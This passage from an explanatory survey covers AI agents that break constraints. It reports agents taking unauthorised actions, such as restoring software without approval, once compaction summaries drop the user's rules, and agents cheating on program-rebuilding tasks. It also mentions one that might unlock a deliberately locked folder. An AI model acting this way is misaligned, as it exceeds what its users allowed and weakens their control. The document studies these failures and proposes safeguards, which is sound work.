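| GPT-5-Mini | 85% | 62% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 43% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 29% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 18% | 0.80 |

The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a permitted plan slightly more often than GPT-5, but about half as many of its plans succeeded. Many plans violated no prohibitions but would not have worked. Across all ten models, 18% of tasks ended because the model kept breaking constraints it had already encountered.

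Liu and colleagues gave four of the models a list of all known constraints at every turn. The share of permitted plans typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. In another test, the models were told what was wrong with their permitted plans. Success rates rose by about 10 points, but the models often broke constraints they had previously respected. The share of permitted plans fell by about 40 points for two open models and about 20 points for two proprietary ones.

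Language models also did the judging, although human ratings largely agreed with theirs. Newer models may do better than the ten tested. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the plans, so a model could harmlessly discover a constraint by breaking it. A real assistant could use the same method safely only if it showed each plan to the user before acting.

### Rules lost in a summary

An agent may also lose a constraint the user gave at the start. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long job fills the context, many agents use compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary omits a user's constraint and describes the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

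*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after such an omission. In one simulated job, an agent may prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but must wait for approval before restoring it. The researchers varied whether the agent's text still contained this rule and whether the forbidden action was available. The agent could always finish the job without breaking a rule, and nobody tried to trick it. The table shows how often five models took an unauthorised action in the first six kinds of job.

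| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9% |
| Rules omitted | 0% | 55% |

The earlier results of zero violations were inevitable because the forbidden action wasn't available. The researchers then tested the agents on ten new kinds of job, under time pressure and with the forbidden action available. The agents took that action in 62% of runs without the rules and in none with them. The rate without the rules ranged from 30% for one model to 92% for another.

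To test whether shortening the text was harmful in itself, Ying and colleagues also tried summaries that kept the rules. The agents again broke none of them, but they broke rules in 87% of runs when the summary left the rules out. The 87% comes from the four kinds of job with the highest rates, so it overstates the typical risk. The 9% in the first test shows that agents sometimes break rules that are still in the text.

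Ying and colleagues removed the rules on purpose, so their study doesn't show how often summaries lose them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often this happened while agents rebuilt programs from scratch. The agents had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, even though the summary instructions included an explicit request to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

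Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of these. It omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from the files it has already written what it was building, but not which folders it was told not to touch.

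In the program-building test, agents began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules don't explain why they cheated. An agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down.

*Lost in Context Compaction* suggests extracting constraints and storing them separately from the summary. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent record of permissions, prohibitions and stopping conditions. Soteria's monitor similarly keeps its formal rules in a separate program that no summary can alter. Training with constraints, as in SafeGen-LLM, doesn't provide such a record for a rule that a user adds during the job.

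### Repairing the model after a surprise

An agent first has to notice that something has changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that learns symbolic rules for predicting the results of its actions. When several predictions in a row are wrong, it starts updating both the rules and its policy. If designers set the required number of errors low, the agent reacts to chance events, but if they set it high, the agent can repeat a harmful action several times before it reacts.

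*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) separates noticing a change from adapting to it. It tests agents that work by typing commands, after changing something that a successful strategy relied on, such as by making a folder read-only. It compares how often agents succeed with and without being told about the change. If telling them helps a lot, their main difficulty was noticing it. Because the test accepts any way of completing the original task, an agent that made the folder writable again might count as having adapted, even if somebody had locked it deliberately.

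Once the agent knows its domain model is wrong, it has to decide what to correct. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) asks language models to suggest single changes to a faulty domain model, such as adding a precondition or removing an effect. In one version, the language models also receive examples of plans that should work and plans that should fail at a certain step. The repairs can't introduce new predicates, the terms from which a domain model builds its fluents. A repair could add a missing effect, but not the server's nightly clean-up if the domain model has no predicate for it.

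Several repairs may also explain the same surprise. If copying to tape fails, the tape may be full, write-protected or damaged. An agent that assumes the tape is full might wipe it to make room and destroy a colleague's backup. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) compared committing to one repair with keeping all those that fit the observations.

They simulated 24 devices, each with two stages, A and B, that work only under certain settings. The controller starts with a wrong model of these conditions. It can try a pair of settings, pay for a test, or use a backup method that always works and costs 8. If the two stages cost *c*_A and *c*_B and work with probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, the expected cost of trying them is

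*c*_A + *p*_A · *c*_B + 8(1 − *p*_A · *p*_B).

Suppose each stage costs 1.5 and stage A is certain to work. If the possible repairs give stage B a 50% chance of working, trying the stages has an expected cost of 7, which is better than the backup. At 30%, the expected cost is 8.6, so the backup is better. A controller that commits to one repair has to treat stage B's chance as either 0 or 1.

GPT-6-Astra proposed a repair for each stage. Without any tests, the controller's costs were 2.14% lower when it gave half the weight to this repair and spread the other half over all the repairs that fit than when it relied on the proposed repair alone. When the controller did many jobs and learned from each, giving every repair equal weight cost less than favouring the model's repair, even if the controller that favoured it could also buy tests. Tests were less useful when the controller had to pay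 to set up the device first.

These savings are small and came mostly from some of the devices. The backup method also made every mistake recoverable, so the experiment doesn't show how well repair prevents permanent damage. A rule in Hwang and Won's controller could help prevent such damage. To test stage B, the controller must first get stage A to work, and it uses only settings that every remaining repair predicts will succeed. An agent could require the same agreement before any irreversible action. It would then leave the colleague's tape alone as long as any remaining repair predicted that wiping it would destroy a backup.
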